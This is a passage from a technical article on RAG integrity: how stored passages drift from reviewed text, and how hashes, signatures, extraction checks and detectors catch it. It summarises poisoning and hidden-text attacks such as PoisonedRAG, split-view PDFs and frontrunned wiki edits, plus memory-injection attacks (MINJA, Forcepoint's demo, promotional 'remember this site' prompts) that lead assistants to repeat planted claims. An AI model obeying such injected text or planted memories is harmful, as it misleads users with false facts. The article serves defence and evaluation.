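# Trust Weighting for Retrieved Documents When Stored Text May Differ from What Was Reviewed

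## How a reviewed document becomes stored text, and where the two come apart

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions from documents outside the model. A program searches a store of text for pieces relevant to the question and pastes them into the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them. Organisations use RAG because, as Tang, Li and colleagues note in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), a model cannot answer questions about a client's files or yesterday's news if it never trained on them.

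Many organisations check a document before they let a retrieval system use it. The model then reads a short piece of text that several programs have copied, cut up and stored, perhaps months after the check, rather than the document that was checked. The reviewed text is the exact text that someone examined and approved, the stored text is what the store holds now, and any difference between them is a mismatch. Trust weighting gives a retrieved piece more or less influence on the answer, depending on the evidence that it is still the approved text, that it came from a known supplier, and that the supplier is usually right.

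Suppose a tax agency publishes a page stating that a single filer may take a standard deduction of $15,000. A reviewer reads the page and approves it. Some months later, the store holds the same sentence with $15,500 in it. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026), a proposal for protecting government question-answering systems, includes these two figures in one of ten scenarios where altered text would lead a model to misinform the public. Patil worked with constructed documents and no live service, so the case is hypothetical. It is still a good illustration because $15,500 looks as plausible as $15,000 to anyone who does not already know the rule.

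### From the web page to the store

A program called a loader first fetches the page. If the reviewer read it on Monday and the loader fetches it on Thursday, any changes the agency made in between enter the store without review. An attacker can time a change to fall in that gap. The agency may also update its page after the fetch, in which case the store keeps serving the old version, which still matches what the reviewer approved.

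Next, an extractor converts the web page or PDF into plain text. It can include text that is invisible on the screen or drop text that readers see. If the deduction is in a table, an extractor that loses the column headings leaves "$15,000" with no sign of which filers it applies to. Two extractors can also produce different text from the same file, even when neither has been tampered with. The *RAGtrap* paper (Kapelinski and Kreutz, 2026), which describes a system for tracing and removing bad text, lists a PDF re-extracted with a different software library among the cases where an exact comparison fails.

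A splitter then cuts the plain text into passages, which many papers call chunks. The passage is the unit that the system stores, searches and shows to the model. *Development of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Virtual Assistant for Enhanced Information Discovery* (2026), which describes an assistant for the Rubin Observatory, gives typical settings of 1,000 characters per passage, with 50 characters shared between neighbours. Its splitter cuts at paragraph breaks where possible, then at line breaks, then at the ends of sentences. Cruder splitters cut at a fixed length, which Tang and colleagues say "severs content mid-thought".

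Splitting a document into passages can mislead even when the wording stays the same. Suppose the agency's page gives the $15,000 figure and then, two paragraphs down, a lower limit for anyone whose parents claim them as a dependant. If the rule ends up in one passage and the exception in the next, an overlap of 50 characters is far too short to include both in the same passage. The search may then return the rule without the exception, even though the reviewer approved them together.

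A longer overlap lowers that risk, but it also duplicates text in the store, as *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* (2026) points out. Someone can then edit one copy of a repeated sentence but not the other, which leaves contradictory versions in the store.

Some pipelines also discard text. The one in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) drops every fragment of 20 tokens or fewer (a token is a word or part of a word). The paper records, for each passage size tested, whether the right answer is still present after this preparation. A one-line correction at the foot of the tax page could be lost this way before anyone asks a question.

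Other pipelines add text. Tang and colleagues describe two such methods. Doc2query generates questions a document might answer and appends them to the document before indexing. RAPTOR groups passages, summarises each group, and then summarises the summaries. If the search returns a summary, the model receives sentences that no reviewer has seen, even though a reviewer approved every source document.

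### From the store to the prompt

To make passages searchable, a small model turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers placed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The embedding model in *A Systems-Level Analysis* produces 384 numbers per passage. When a question arrives, the system embeds it too and scores every passage:

score(question, passage) = sim(E(question), E(passage))

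Here E is the embedding model and sim measures the closeness between two lists of numbers, commonly as the cosine of the angle between them. The retriever returns the *k* passages with the highest scores. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the standard design, in which the language model then receives the question, the retrieved passages and an instruction, and writes its answer. The retrieval step, called similarity search, measures only closeness of topic, so a false sentence about the standard deduction is as close to a question about it as a true sentence is.

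Someone can edit a stored passage in place without changing its identifier or labels, so the altered passage keeps the trust given to the original. Patil tested such edits on a store of 500 Wikipedia passages, replacing 20 of them with copies in which a single number differed, such as 1789 for 1788. The edited passages had an average embedding similarity of 0.9964 to the originals, where 1 would mean no difference. RAGShield had stopped every poisoned document that arrived as a new document, but it caught none of these edits, and the attack succeeded on 17.5% of questions. Because the store was so small, that success rate is weak evidence about larger stores. The similarity is more informative, because it means a search will find the wrong number about as readily as the right one. If an editor changes the text but leaves the old embedding in place, the edit does not affect the search.

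Restoring an old backup can also make stored text differ from the latest reviewed version. If an operator restores last month's copy after a disk failure, passages that reviewers have since corrected or withdrawn come back. These passages were once approved, and any record restored from the same backup will match them.

The last point at which text can change is after retrieval. Kapelinski and Kreutz mention re-rankers (programs that reorder the retrieved passages) and formatters that alter a passage before it reaches the model. Checking the store won't detect this kind of change, because it appears only in the prompt.

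### Hashes and signatures

Two tools from cryptography help an operator notice such changes. The first is a content hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text. RAGtrap and RAGShield both use SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit hash for a text of any length. The same bytes always give the same hash, and changing any byte changes the hash. The operator can therefore hash the reviewed text, keep the result, and later compare it with a fresh hash of the stored text. The comparison doesn't show how much has changed. Replacing $15,000 with $15,500 produces a mismatch, and so does adding a space.

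The holder of a secret key computes a digital signature from the key and the data, and anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder signed exactly that data. For each passage, the operator in RAGtrap signs a small record containing the passage's content hash. Kapelinski and Kreutz warn that a valid record attached to the wrong passage still passes the signature check, because the signature covers only the record. Catching the swap requires hashing the passage again and comparing the result with the hash in the record.

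### Who can change the text

Most of these changes have both an innocent and a hostile version, and the text alone often will not show which one occurred.

| Where the text changes | Who could do it on purpose | How it happens by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Source page, after review | Owner of the source, or an outsider who can edit it | The agency issues a routine update |
| Extraction | Author of the file, by hiding text in it | A new software version reads the layout differently |
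| Splitting | Author of the file, by placing an exception far from its rule | The cut falls between rule and exception |
| New passage that bypasses review | Insider with write access | A script loads a folder of drafts |
| In-place edit | Insider or operator | A bulk find-and-replace reaches too far |
| Restored backup | Operator | Recovery from a disk failure |
| Rewriting after retrieval | Operator, or supplier of the component | A formatter trims the passage to fit |

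An outside contributor, who has the least power, can edit a wiki or file a public comment and hope that the loader collects it, but cannot change a passage already in the store. The owner of a source can change what the page serves at any time, and the new text still has the genuine address. Becoming an owner can be cheap. Kapelinski and Kreutz cite earlier research which found that buying US$60 worth of expired web domains would have given someone control of 0.01% of each of two public image datasets.

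An insider with write access can make the edit from $15,000 to $15,500 directly. Patil also considers insiders who hold a valid signing key, whose false documents therefore carry valid signatures. The operator has more access than either, controlling the store, the records and usually the key. RAGtrap assumes an honest operator and excludes in-place edits because they require the operator's own access. That limit is reasonable for a tool meant to trace bad sources, but it leaves out the running example. If an operator rewrites both the passage and its record, only a copy of the record held by someone else can reveal the change.

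Some attackers tamper with the retriever instead of altering the stored text. Tran and colleagues treat the stored documents, the retriever and the language model as different attack surfaces. A tampered retriever can favour the attacker's passages while every other passage in the store still matches its record.

Research has concentrated on the attacks. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that 42 of 64 attack papers cover attacks on the knowledge before retrieval, while 4 of 56 defence papers mainly cover protecting the integrity and provenance of the store or repairing it. Experts chose most of the surveyed papers from a pool of 552 eligible ones, so the exact ratio depends on their choices, but a gap of about ten to one would remain large even if many of those choices changed.

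### How much a few passages can do

The best-known evidence comes from *PoisonedRAG*, in which Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) picked a wrong answer to each of 100 questions in each of three datasets. They had GPT-4 write five passages of about 30 words supporting each wrong answer, and put the question at the front of each passage. They then added these passages to stores of 2.7 to 8.8 million clean texts, and the retriever returned five texts per question. The simulated attacker could not read the store, query the language model or inspect the retriever. Across eight language models, the system gave the attacker's answer to between 88% and 99% of the targeted questions.

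The attack works because the retriever finds each passage and the model uses it to answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia, passages containing only the question were always retrieved but produced the wrong answer for only 3% of questions. Passages containing only the false text filled about half of the five retrieval places and produced the wrong answer for 69% of questions. Passages with the question followed by the false text did so for 97%.

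Using five poisoned passages to fill five retrieval places favors the attacker, and *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) objects that the attack works only when poisoned texts outnumber those with the correct answer. Zou and colleagues also tested fewer poisoned passages. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 48% of the time with one poisoned passage among the five and 76% with two. These results may not refute the objection, since the other passages were clean but did not necessarily contain the correct answer. The objection has less force against an in-place edit, which replaces a correct passage with a wrong one. If the tax page was the only document in the store that stated the deduction, the store no longer contains a correct passage to contradict the false one.

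These results are from early 2024, on models from 2023 or earlier. Kapelinski and Kreutz repeated the test in 2026 with the published poisoned passages, a different retriever and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model with about 3 billion parameters, and got the attacker's answer on 98 of 100 questions. The weakness is therefore present in at least one newer model, but neither experiment included the strongest systems of 2026. Zou and colleagues found lower rates, between 52% and 72%, for an agent that searched in several steps. They say the attack sometimes fails because clean passages are also retrieved or because a poisoned passage mentions the correct answer.

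### Unchanged, from whom, and true

The poisoned passages in these experiments would pass a hash check because they were false when they entered the store and did not change afterward. Whether a passage has changed since review, who supplied it, and whether it is true are therefore separate questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

A content hash addresses the first, and a signature addresses the second if the signing key has not been compromised. Neither directly addresses the third, because reviewers can approve mistakes and honest agencies can publish them. In the running example, the hash shows that $15,500 is not what the reviewer approved, but not why the figure differs or which figure is correct. An insider may have falsified it. Or the legislature may have raised the deduction, and a hurried employee may have typed the new amount straight into the store. In that case,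 the passage that fails the check is correct, and the approved text would have passed despite being wrong.

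## Review the text the model will read

A content hash can show that the stored text hasn't changed since it was hashed, but not that anyone read it. Suppose a reviewer opens the tax agency's guidance as a PDF, sees a standard deduction of $15,000 and approves the file. The loader then runs the same file through an extractor, which returns $15,500, and the pipeline hashes and stores that output. Every later check finds that the stored text matches its hash, even though the reviewer approved a different figure.

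In one respect, the operator is worse off than with no check, because a mismatch would have prompted someone to look. The same failure occurs when a web page changes between the review and the download. When an assistant writes its own notes for later use, there may be no reviewed text to compare them with.

### PDFs that look one way and read another

A PDF viewer follows instructions in the file to draw the shapes of characters, while a text extractor uses separate information in the file to work out which letters those shapes represent. The PDF standard doesn't require the displayed and extracted text to match. This separation has legitimate uses, since it lets people search and copy text set in unusual fonts and lets screen readers read it aloud.

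Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, call a file that exploits this separation a split-view PDF. They set two conditions for faithful extraction. Let V(D) be the claims a person can see in document D, and X(D) the claims in the extracted text:

- Soundness: X(D) contains no material claim that is absent from V(D) or contradicts it.
- Completeness: X(D) omits nothing in V(D) whose absence would change the result of the task.

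A claim is material if it changes the answer to a question or the facts in a summary. Losing a line break therefore violates neither soundness nor completeness. Extracting $15,500 from a page that shows $15,000 violates soundness, and losing the exception for dependants violates completeness.

Liu and Ming found 25 mechanisms that make the two views differ and sorted them into four families. The last column gives examples of each family for the tax page.

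| Family | Mechanisms | What happens | Possible effect on the tax page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic override | 3 | The file declares different text for characters that the viewer draws normally | The page shows $15,000 and the extractor returns $15,500 |
| Hidden injection | 11 | The file contains text that the viewer does not show | An unseen sentence withdraws the deduction |
| Reading-order split | 3 | The extractor takes visible words in a different order | Amounts end up beside the wrong filers |
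| Font-decoding split | 8 | The font information is incomplete, so the extractor guesses the letters | Digits come out rearranged or as unrelated characters |

Only hidden injection uses hidden text. For the other 14 mechanisms, a filter that looks for invisible words has nothing to find.

To find the mechanisms, Liu and Ming had a language model search a machine-readable version of the PDF standard for passages that programs might reasonably interpret differently. They treated its suggestions only as guesses and built 532 groups of test files from them. When they ran the files through several open-source PDF engines, 154 groups produced different outputs and 72 produced different text. They then merged the duplicates and kept the cases with a stable appearance and one identifiable cause.

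Each of the 25 mechanisms worked on at least one of 16 PDF programs. Adobe Acrobat had the fewest failures, with 9, and Pdfium had the most, with 22. Among the tools developers use to feed documents to language models, failures ranged from 10 for LlamaParse to 20 for PyPDF. The counts exclude cases where the program crashed or returned nothing, so a low count doesn't always mean the program extracted the right text.

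Liu and Ming then sent one-page documents to seven commercial AI services in March 2026, with ordinary requests to summarise the document or answer a question from it. They counted a service as exposed to a mechanism if the false claim appeared in at least one of ten attempts. Exposure ranged from 12 mechanisms for Gemini 3 to 21 for GPT-5.4. This standard is lenient, but 161 of the 169 successful combinations of mechanism, service and task worked at least eight times in ten. As a control, they removed the mechanism from each document and repeated the requests 1,260 times, and the false claim never appeared.

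Three Anthropic models were exposed to the same 15 mechanisms despite quite different abilities, which suggests that they share the software that reads the file. GPT-5.4 was exposed to 21 mechanisms through OpenAI's interface but 17 through Microsoft Azure. Vendors change this software without notice, so the March figures may already be out of date. An operator has to test the extractor in its own pipeline and retest it after an upgrade.

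### Office documents lose text as well as gain it

A Word, Excel or PowerPoint file is a package of linked parts. The main text is in one part, while footers, footnotes, speaker notes and display rules are in others. Extractors differ in how they select which parts to read. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) placed unique marker strings in the locations that can hold text, ran ten popular extractors on the files, and looked for the markers in the output.

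In 31 kinds of location, at least one extractor's output differed from what a person sees in the application's default view. Extractors returned text not visible in that view in 19 of them and dropped visible text in the other 12. PowerPoint extractors mostly added text, such as speaker notes, hidden slides and words placed beyond the edge of the slide. Word extractors mostly dropped text, including headers, footers, footnotes, text boxes and tracked insertions.

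Missing text is harder to notice than added text because nothing in the extracted text marks the gap. Li's example is a pump manual whose footer gives a maximum safe pressure of 80 psi. An extractor that reads only the body returns a manual that reads smoothly but omits the limit. Tracked changes can also be lost. If a lawyer adds "not" to a draft with change tracking on, everyone who opens the file sees it, but some extractors omit it.

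All of this can happen without an attacker. Li looked for these features in 2,229 real files from a forensic research collection and government open-data sites. Of the Word documents, 56% had footers, 13% had footnotes and 7% contained hidden text. Of the presentations, 71% had speaker notes. A reviewer who approves a presentation after seeing only the slide show will therefore often miss some of the text that is later stored.

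Extracted text can also mislead when no words have been added or dropped. Excel can store 1,000,000 in a cell and display it as $1,000, a common way to show figures in thousands. Six of seven spreadsheet extractors returned the stored number. About 7% of the real spreadsheets had a format that materially changed a displayed value. On slides, the file format defines no reading order for separate text boxes, and four of five extractors put Li's test boxes in an order no reader would follow. An attacker can use this to turn "Contractor indemnifies Client" into "Client indemnifies Contractor".

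Li built five misleading files and tested each one ten times on each of four chat assistants and four coding agents in October 2026. In 64% of the 400 trials, the system gave the false reading without mentioning any discrepancy. The spreadsheet had the highest rate, at 88%. Because the test used only five files, the 64% rate is weak evidence about office documents in general.

Anthropic's Claude chat assistant gave the false reading in 80% of trials, but the company's coding agent, Claude Code, did so in only 24%, because it often unpacked the file and inspected the parts. A model in a retrieval system usually can't do this, because it receives a passage rather than the file.

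Another of Li's experiments is closer to that situation. Three recent models (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4) received only extracted text and a neutral question about it. All three gave the false reading in every trial with the misleading extraction and the correct one in every trial with a clean version. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the inflated spreadsheet total against the individual items, but the extractor had inflated those by the same factor, so the sum agreed. An operator can't rely on the model to notice an extraction fault when the rest of the passage contains the same fault.

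### Measuring and detecting hidden text

Hidden text is the easiest of these problems to screen for automatically. It is also a proven route into retrieval systems: Patil cites an attack called PhantomText, which put invisible text in standard document formats and succeeded 74.4% of the time across five RAG frameworks. RAGShield's response is to strip out the hidden material, a step called normalisation, and measure how much shorter the text becomes:

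δ(d) = 1 − |normalise(d)| / |raw(d)|

Here |raw(d)| is the length of document *d* before stripping and |normalise(d)| is its length afterwards. RAGShield flags a document when δ is above 0.05 and blocks it when δ is above 0.20. If a page has 1,000 visible characters and 100 hidden ones, δ is 1 − 1,000/1,100, or about 0.09, so RAGShield flags it. With 300 hidden characters, δ is about 0.23, so RAGShield blocks it.

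δ measures the amount of hidden text, not its meaning. Suppose the tax page says that a dependant "may claim the full deduction", and someone hides the word "not" after "may". The model would then read the opposite of what the reviewer approved, but the word and its space add only four characters. On a page with 1,000 visible characters, δ is 1 − 1,000/1,004, or about 0.004, which is less than a twelfth of the level that triggers a flag.

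An attacker can hide more text in a longer document. If *n* characters are visible, up to *n*/19 more can be hidden before δ passes 0.05. For 20,000 visible characters, that is about 1,050 hidden ones, enough for roughly five false passages of the 30-word length that Zou and colleagues used in PoisonedRAG. Measuring δ separately for each passage would catch passages of that size but still miss the single word.

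Replacing $15,000 with $15,500 through a semantic override gives a δ of zero, because no text is hidden. A dropped footer also gives zero, because it is missing from both lengths. The measure can also produce false positives. If the normaliser treats speaker notes as hidden text, a presentation with short slides and long notes will be blocked even though its author did nothing wrong.

The result also depends on which kinds of hidden text the normaliser can recognise. Patil describes one that removes zero-width characters (characters that take up no space on the screen), hidden layers and invisible web elements, but the table of RAGShield's implemented features lists only the removal of zero-width characters. RAGShield stopped all eight hidden-text documents in Patil's test, but this is little evidence that it would stop text hidden in ways its normaliser does not yet handle.

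RAGShield computes its hash from the normalised text. If the pipeline stores the raw text, the hidden words reach the model even though the hash of the normalised text still matches. The pipeline has to store the same version of the text that it hashes.

A trained detector can use more evidence than length. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 29,322 PDFs from 4,983 one-page documents to test such detectors. Of these, 9,774 contained hidden instructions to a language model, and the rest were clean originals or harmless variants of the same documents. They included the harmless variants so that a detector could not succeed just by spotting that a program had modified the file.

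PromptGuard, Meta's classifier for malicious instructions, found only about 25% of the injected files when given only the extracted text. A detector that also used features of the PDF's structure, such as the position and size of the characters, found 971 of 973 injected files in a held-out test, with 78 false alarms on 1,946 harmless files. Extraction removes the evidence that the text was invisible, so screening has to happen first.

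However, structure alone was not enough. The best detector using only structure had an F1 score of 0.651, compared with 0.960 for the combined detector. F1 balances missed files against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. A simple model based on word frequencies scored perfectly, but Thienpreecha and Subramanian discounted that result because the model relied on marker words left by their own file generator.

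Nearly all of the combined detector's false alarms must have come from the harmless variants rather than the clean originals. The detector made 80 errors in the whole held-out test, and about 80 in the 1,946 files that were either injected or harmless variants, where it was right 95.9% of the time. That puts the false-alarm rate on variants at about 8%. Real PDFs have often passed through several programs, so they may resemble the variants more than the originals.

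All the files were synthetic, and the detector did badly on some hiding methods it was not trained on. One of these methods spells out a message through the arrangement of ordinary text. The detector ranked the injected file above its harmless partner in only 42% of those pairs, slightly worse than guessing. The benchmark also covers instructions but not false facts, so a detector that learns to recognize hidden commands may not flag a false figure such as "$15,500".

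### Choosing what the reviewer approves

The most direct remedy is to show the reviewer the extracted text and hash exactly what they approve, so that the hash refers to text a person has read. Extraction also makes hidden sentences visible to the reviewer. But a reviewer with only the extracted text can't tell that a footer is missing, and "Client indemnifies Contractor" reads like a normal clause even if extraction got it wrong. The reviewer therefore needs to see the original page beside the extracted text.

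Another option is to turn each page into an image and read the text from that, which keeps invisible text out of the store. This is much slower than scanning the file's structure for warning signs. Liu and Ming measured more than 20 seconds per PDF for drawing the pages and running character recognition, against less than 0.3 seconds for a program that does the structural scan.

In Gemini's web chat, none of the 25 mechanisms worked on documents of 1, 40 or 80 pages, but 21 worked when the document had 120 pages. Liu and Ming infer that the service reads images of shorter documents and switches to extracted text for long ones without telling the user, possibly because of cost. They observed the change in behaviour, but their explanation is a guess because they can only test the service from outside. An operator who relies on a vendor to read page images should test the service with the longest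 documents the operator expects to store.

Images also have no single correct version. Li describes a Word paragraph that reads "the contract is valid", with a floating text box containing "not". The reader may see "the contract is not valid", depending on where a program places the box. Character recognition can also make mistakes, and a misread digit in a tax figure does as much harm as a forged one. Someone still has to review the transcription because it is new text.

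The remaining option is to produce both versions and hold any document where they differ. Li's tool, Prism, does this for Office files. It uses the rules of the file format to work out what the application would display, which takes about half a millisecond per document. When the rules don't fully determine the layout, it renders the page with two separate programs and has a vision model read the images, which takes about 12 seconds. Nearly all presentations need this slower step, but only about 21% of Word documents and 4% of spreadsheets do.

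Prism can replace the existing extractor or only check it. As a replacement, it recovered the visible text in all five of Li's attacks. Li then made 28 more misleading files and asked three models a question about each. All 84 answers were wrong when the models read an ordinary extractor's text, and no model was misled when reading Prism's. This is a fair test of whether Prism works as designed, but the files covered only the mechanisms it was built to handle. Li notes that text in a tiny font can get past the fast component, and had not yet tested the slow component on such text.

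As a checker, Prism flagged 5 of 193 harmless documents, or 2.6%. Some of the five contained real differences, such as text beyond the edge of a slide. The rate may be higher in an ordinary archive. In Li's larger sample, more than half the Word documents had a footer, and an extractor that drops footers creates a real difference in each. It is better to change the extractor so that it keeps footers, because a checker that reports every missing footer will send reviewers a great many documents, and one that ignores them will miss the 80 psi limit.

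The checker also accepts lines in a different order, to avoid flagging presentations whose boxes were added out of sequence, so it can miss the reversed indemnity clause. Liu and Ming's PDF scanner instead can flag harmless files. It raised high-confidence warnings about fonts in 6.8% of 4,722 academic papers, and all 30 that they inspected by hand were harmless side effects of typesetting software. They recommend using the scanner to decide which files need a closer comparison, and advise against blocking a file on its warning alone.

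Most stores can reasonably compare every document's extracted text with its page automatically, hold the documents where the two differ, and have a reviewer approve the held text with the page alongside. Where a single figure matters as much as it does on the tax page, the reviewer should see both versions of every document. In either case, the reviewer has to approve the text after the pipeline has extracted it and split it into passages, along with any summaries or generated questions the pipeline adds.

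### Web pages that change before collection

Attackers can also exploit the gap between review and download, without any trick in the file itself. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) describes two such attacks on training data, and both also apply to a retrieval store that collects web pages.

They called the first attack split-view poisoning, which is different from split-view PDFs. A dataset's curators look at the content at certain web addresses and publish the list of addresses. When others download the content later, someone else may control some of the addresses and serve something different. The earlier example of US$60 worth of expired domains comes from this work.

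In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker who knows when a program will copy a public wiki makes a false edit shortly beforehand. Volunteers may remove the edit within minutes, but the program has already copied it. For example, if the program copies a page every night at 2:00, an edit made at 1:55 and reversed at 2:10 is live on the wiki for 15 minutes but stays in the stored copy for 24 hours, or for a month if the program runs monthly.

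The remedy for the first attack is to download the page once and use the saved snapshot for everything that follows. The pipeline extracts text from the snapshot, the reviewer reads that text, and the same text goes into the store. The snapshot should be the loader's copy, not one saved from the reviewer's browser, because a website can send different pages to different visitors. If a second download is unavoidable, the operator can compare its hash with that of the first before admitting anything. Hashing the extracted text works better than hashing the whole page, which will often fail the comparison because advertisements or dates have changed.

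A snapshot offers less protection against frontrunning. It guarantees that the reviewer and the model see the same text, but that text may contain the false edit, and the reviewer has to recognise it. Collecting at irregular times makes the attack harder to plan. The operator can also fetch the page again a day later and hold any passage that has changed, since many false edits would be gone by then. This delays genuine corrections by a day, which is reasonable for tax rules but not for storm warnings.

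Snapshots also go out of date when the agency updates its page. The loader can check the live page for changes, as long as a change starts a new review and doesn't automatically replace the stored text.

### Notes that an assistant writes for itself

Many AI assistants keep a memory between conversations. The assistant writes short entries about the user's preferences, past work or useful facts, and the software later retrieves them and adds them to the prompt. Usually nobody has approved the wording, so there is no reviewed text. The software could hash an entry when the assistant creates it, but a later match would only show that the entry had not changed since then.

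Companies are already trying to take advantage of this. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, meant to plant promotional entries in an assistant's memory. The links were typically behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary that also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

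The figures count attempts, and Microsoft says their effect varied between assistants and over time. It could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its own Copilot. The links came from email traffic, so the count doesn't show how common the practice is across the web. Still, others are likely to copy the idea, because every company involved was a real business, not a criminal group, and free software for adding such buttons to a website was already available.

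In most of the examples that Microsoft published, companies asked assistants to remember their sites as authoritative or to cite them in future. This is especially awkward for trust weighting, because a system that consulted its own memory when deciding which sources to trust would be relying on the companies' claims about their own sites. Microsoft adds that the trust could spread to comments and forum posts on the same site, which the company may not have written.

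Hidden text can also end up in an agent's memory. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a demonstration by the security company Forcepoint in which a travel assistant visited a web page containing invisible text about a fake emergency booking provider. The extractor passed on the visible and hidden text together, and the assistant saved the claim about the provider as a useful fact. When the user later asked for help with travel, the assistant recommended that provider. By then the page could have been deleted, leaving the memory entry as the only trace of the hidden text.

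An attacker may not need a web page. In MINJA (Memory Injection Attack), the attacker asks the assistant ordinary questions and needs no access to the memory store. The attacker words the questions so that the assistant records a false line of reasoning, then gradually removes the wording that would reveal the attack. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, MINJA planted its entries more than 95% of the time and achieved the attacker's aim more than 70% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B.

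Those numbers probably overstate the danger to a working system. TechRadar also cites a January 2026 paper on assistants that handle health records, which points out that MINJA's results came from idealised conditions and that few people have studied such attacks in realistic ones. All three models are also well behind those of late 2026. The results show that an attacker can write to memory through normal use, but they are a poor guide to how often the attack would succeed today.

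Forcepoint proposes treating every memory entry as untrusted until the software has inspected it. The software would store each entry with its origin, the type of source, whether the user has confirmed it, and a risk score. According to TechRadar, the score rises when an entry contains phrases meant to shape future behaviour, such as "from now on", or introduces an unfamiliar vendor, contact or web domain. Payment details and security contacts count for more, whatever their origin. If a new entry contradicts an old one, the software holds the new one and asks the user. ITPro adds that the software can reject or quarantine high-risk entries, or keep them with an untrusted label.

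These signals would probably catch the promotional prompts that Microsoft found, nearly all of which contain a phrase such as "remember" or "in future conversations". They are less suited to false facts. "The standard deduction for a single filer is $15,500" contains no instructions and no new company name, so only the contradiction check could catch it, and only if the correct figure is already in memory. The signals will also delay honest requests, because users state preferences in similar words, such as "from now on, answer in French".

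Asking the user to confirm an entry creates the reviewed text that was missing. The software must show the user the exact words it will store and where they came from, and it should hash those words once the user agrees. Users can confirm their own preferences, such as wanting short answers, but they often don't know whether ABC Travel Support, the provider in Forcepoint's example, is really an airline's official partner. They may click "yes" because the assistant's wording sounds confident. An assistant could therefore keep confirmed preferences in memory but, for facts about the outside world, save only a reference to a reviewed document, so that the software has to retrieve the passage and check it again each time.

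## Record what was reviewed

After a reviewer approves the text from the extractor and splitter, the operator has to record exactly what was approved. Later checks compare the store with this record, so they cannot test anything it omits. A useful record contains hashes, facts about the source and the review, and a signature over all of them.

### Passages, documents or both

The simplest record is a single hash of the whole approved document. This is little help when a question arrives, because the retriever returns one passage, which a program can't check against a hash of the whole document. The program could split a saved copy of the document again and look for the passage among the results, but that works only if the same document always produces the same passages. If a splitter cuts every 1,000 characters, and a new version of it drops one character near the top of the document, every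 later cut will move.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, study offline devices that receive their documents in signed bundles called knowledge packs. They recommend that each pack's manifest, the signed list of its contents, also record how the publisher split the documents and built the index. A checker with those settings and the same software can repeat the split. Hashing each passage at approval is usually easier, because nobody has to keep an old splitter running.

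Passage hashes alone don't show which passages belong together. If the store has lost the exception for dependants, the passage with the $15,000 rule still matches its own hash. So besides a record for each passage, the operator should keep an entry for the document, with a hash of the saved page and an ordered list of passage hashes. Any summaries or questions the pipeline generates need records too, since the model may read them.

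The operator should also keep the reviewed text, because nobody can recover the $15,000 figure from its hash. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) reports filling in hashes for 7,230 passages in a database and finding no mismatches when the database recomputed them. It cautions that matching hashes don't show that anyone could restore the evidence after an update.

Filling in hashes later also fails to catch earlier changes. If someone altered a passage last week and the operator hashes it today, the altered text will match its hash from then on. The operator has to compute the hash from the text the reviewer approved, at the time of approval.

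### Choosing a canonical form

Two texts can look identical on screen but have different bytes. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, allows "é" to be written as one character or as a plain "e" followed by an accent. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text, the first version takes two bytes and the second takes three, so their hashes differ. The operator therefore needs a canonical form, an agreed way of writing a text as bytes before hashing it.

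RAGtrap hashes the exact UTF-8 bytes of each passage. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) proposes VectorPin, a record format for embeddings and their source text. VectorPin converts the text to a standard form called Unicode NFC before hashing it. NFC joins a letter and its accent into one character wherever Unicode has one for the pair. It also replaces a few duplicate symbols, such as the kelvin sign, which becomes an ordinary K.

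| Change to the stored text | Hash of exact bytes | Hash after NFC |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 becomes $15,500 | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| "é" becomes "e" plus an accent | Mismatch | Match |
| K becomes the kelvin sign | Mismatch | Match |
| Someone inserts a zero-width character | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| Straight quotation marks become curly | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| Windows line endings replace Unix ones | Mismatch | Mismatch |

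Comparing exact bytes produces more false alarms than comparing NFC-normalized text. If a database migration changes how accents are stored, every passage with an accent will fail an exact-byte check at once. Normalizing to NFC first avoids this but misses a few substitutions. These rarely affect a human reader, but they could make a passage harder to find with an exact keyword search. The NFC check still flags harmless changes to spaces, quotation marks and line endings.

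Normalising more would remove those false alarms, but each extra step adds a kind of edit that the hash can't detect. A form that deletes all spaces treats "not able" and "notable" as the same text. NFKC, a stronger Unicode form, turns raised digits into ordinary ones, so "$15,000" with a raised footnote number 1 becomes "$15,0001".

A good compromise is to normalise the text before the review. The pipeline converts the extracted text to NFC with one style of line ending, and the reviewer approves the result. The operator then stores that text and hashes its exact bytes. Differences in how extractors encode accents or line endings no longer cause false alarms, and any later change to a byte still produces a mismatch.

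The record also needs a canonical form, because the signature covers its bytes and databases often reorder a record's fields or add spaces when they save it. VectorPin signs a version with the field names in alphabetical order, no spaces, and no entry for an empty optional field. A verifier rebuilds that version before checking the signature. ThirdKey's *vectorpin 0.1.1*, the documentation for one release of the software, explains that changes in field order or spacing therefore don't affect the check. RAGtrap signs a similar sorted, compact version.

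Small differences in how programs convert a record to bytes can make every signature fail. If a Python program writes "null" for an empty field and a Rust program omits the field, they produce different bytes from the same record. VectorPin's developers publish a shared set of test records, and an automatic test checks the Python and Rust versions against it whenever the Python code changes.

### The fields of a record

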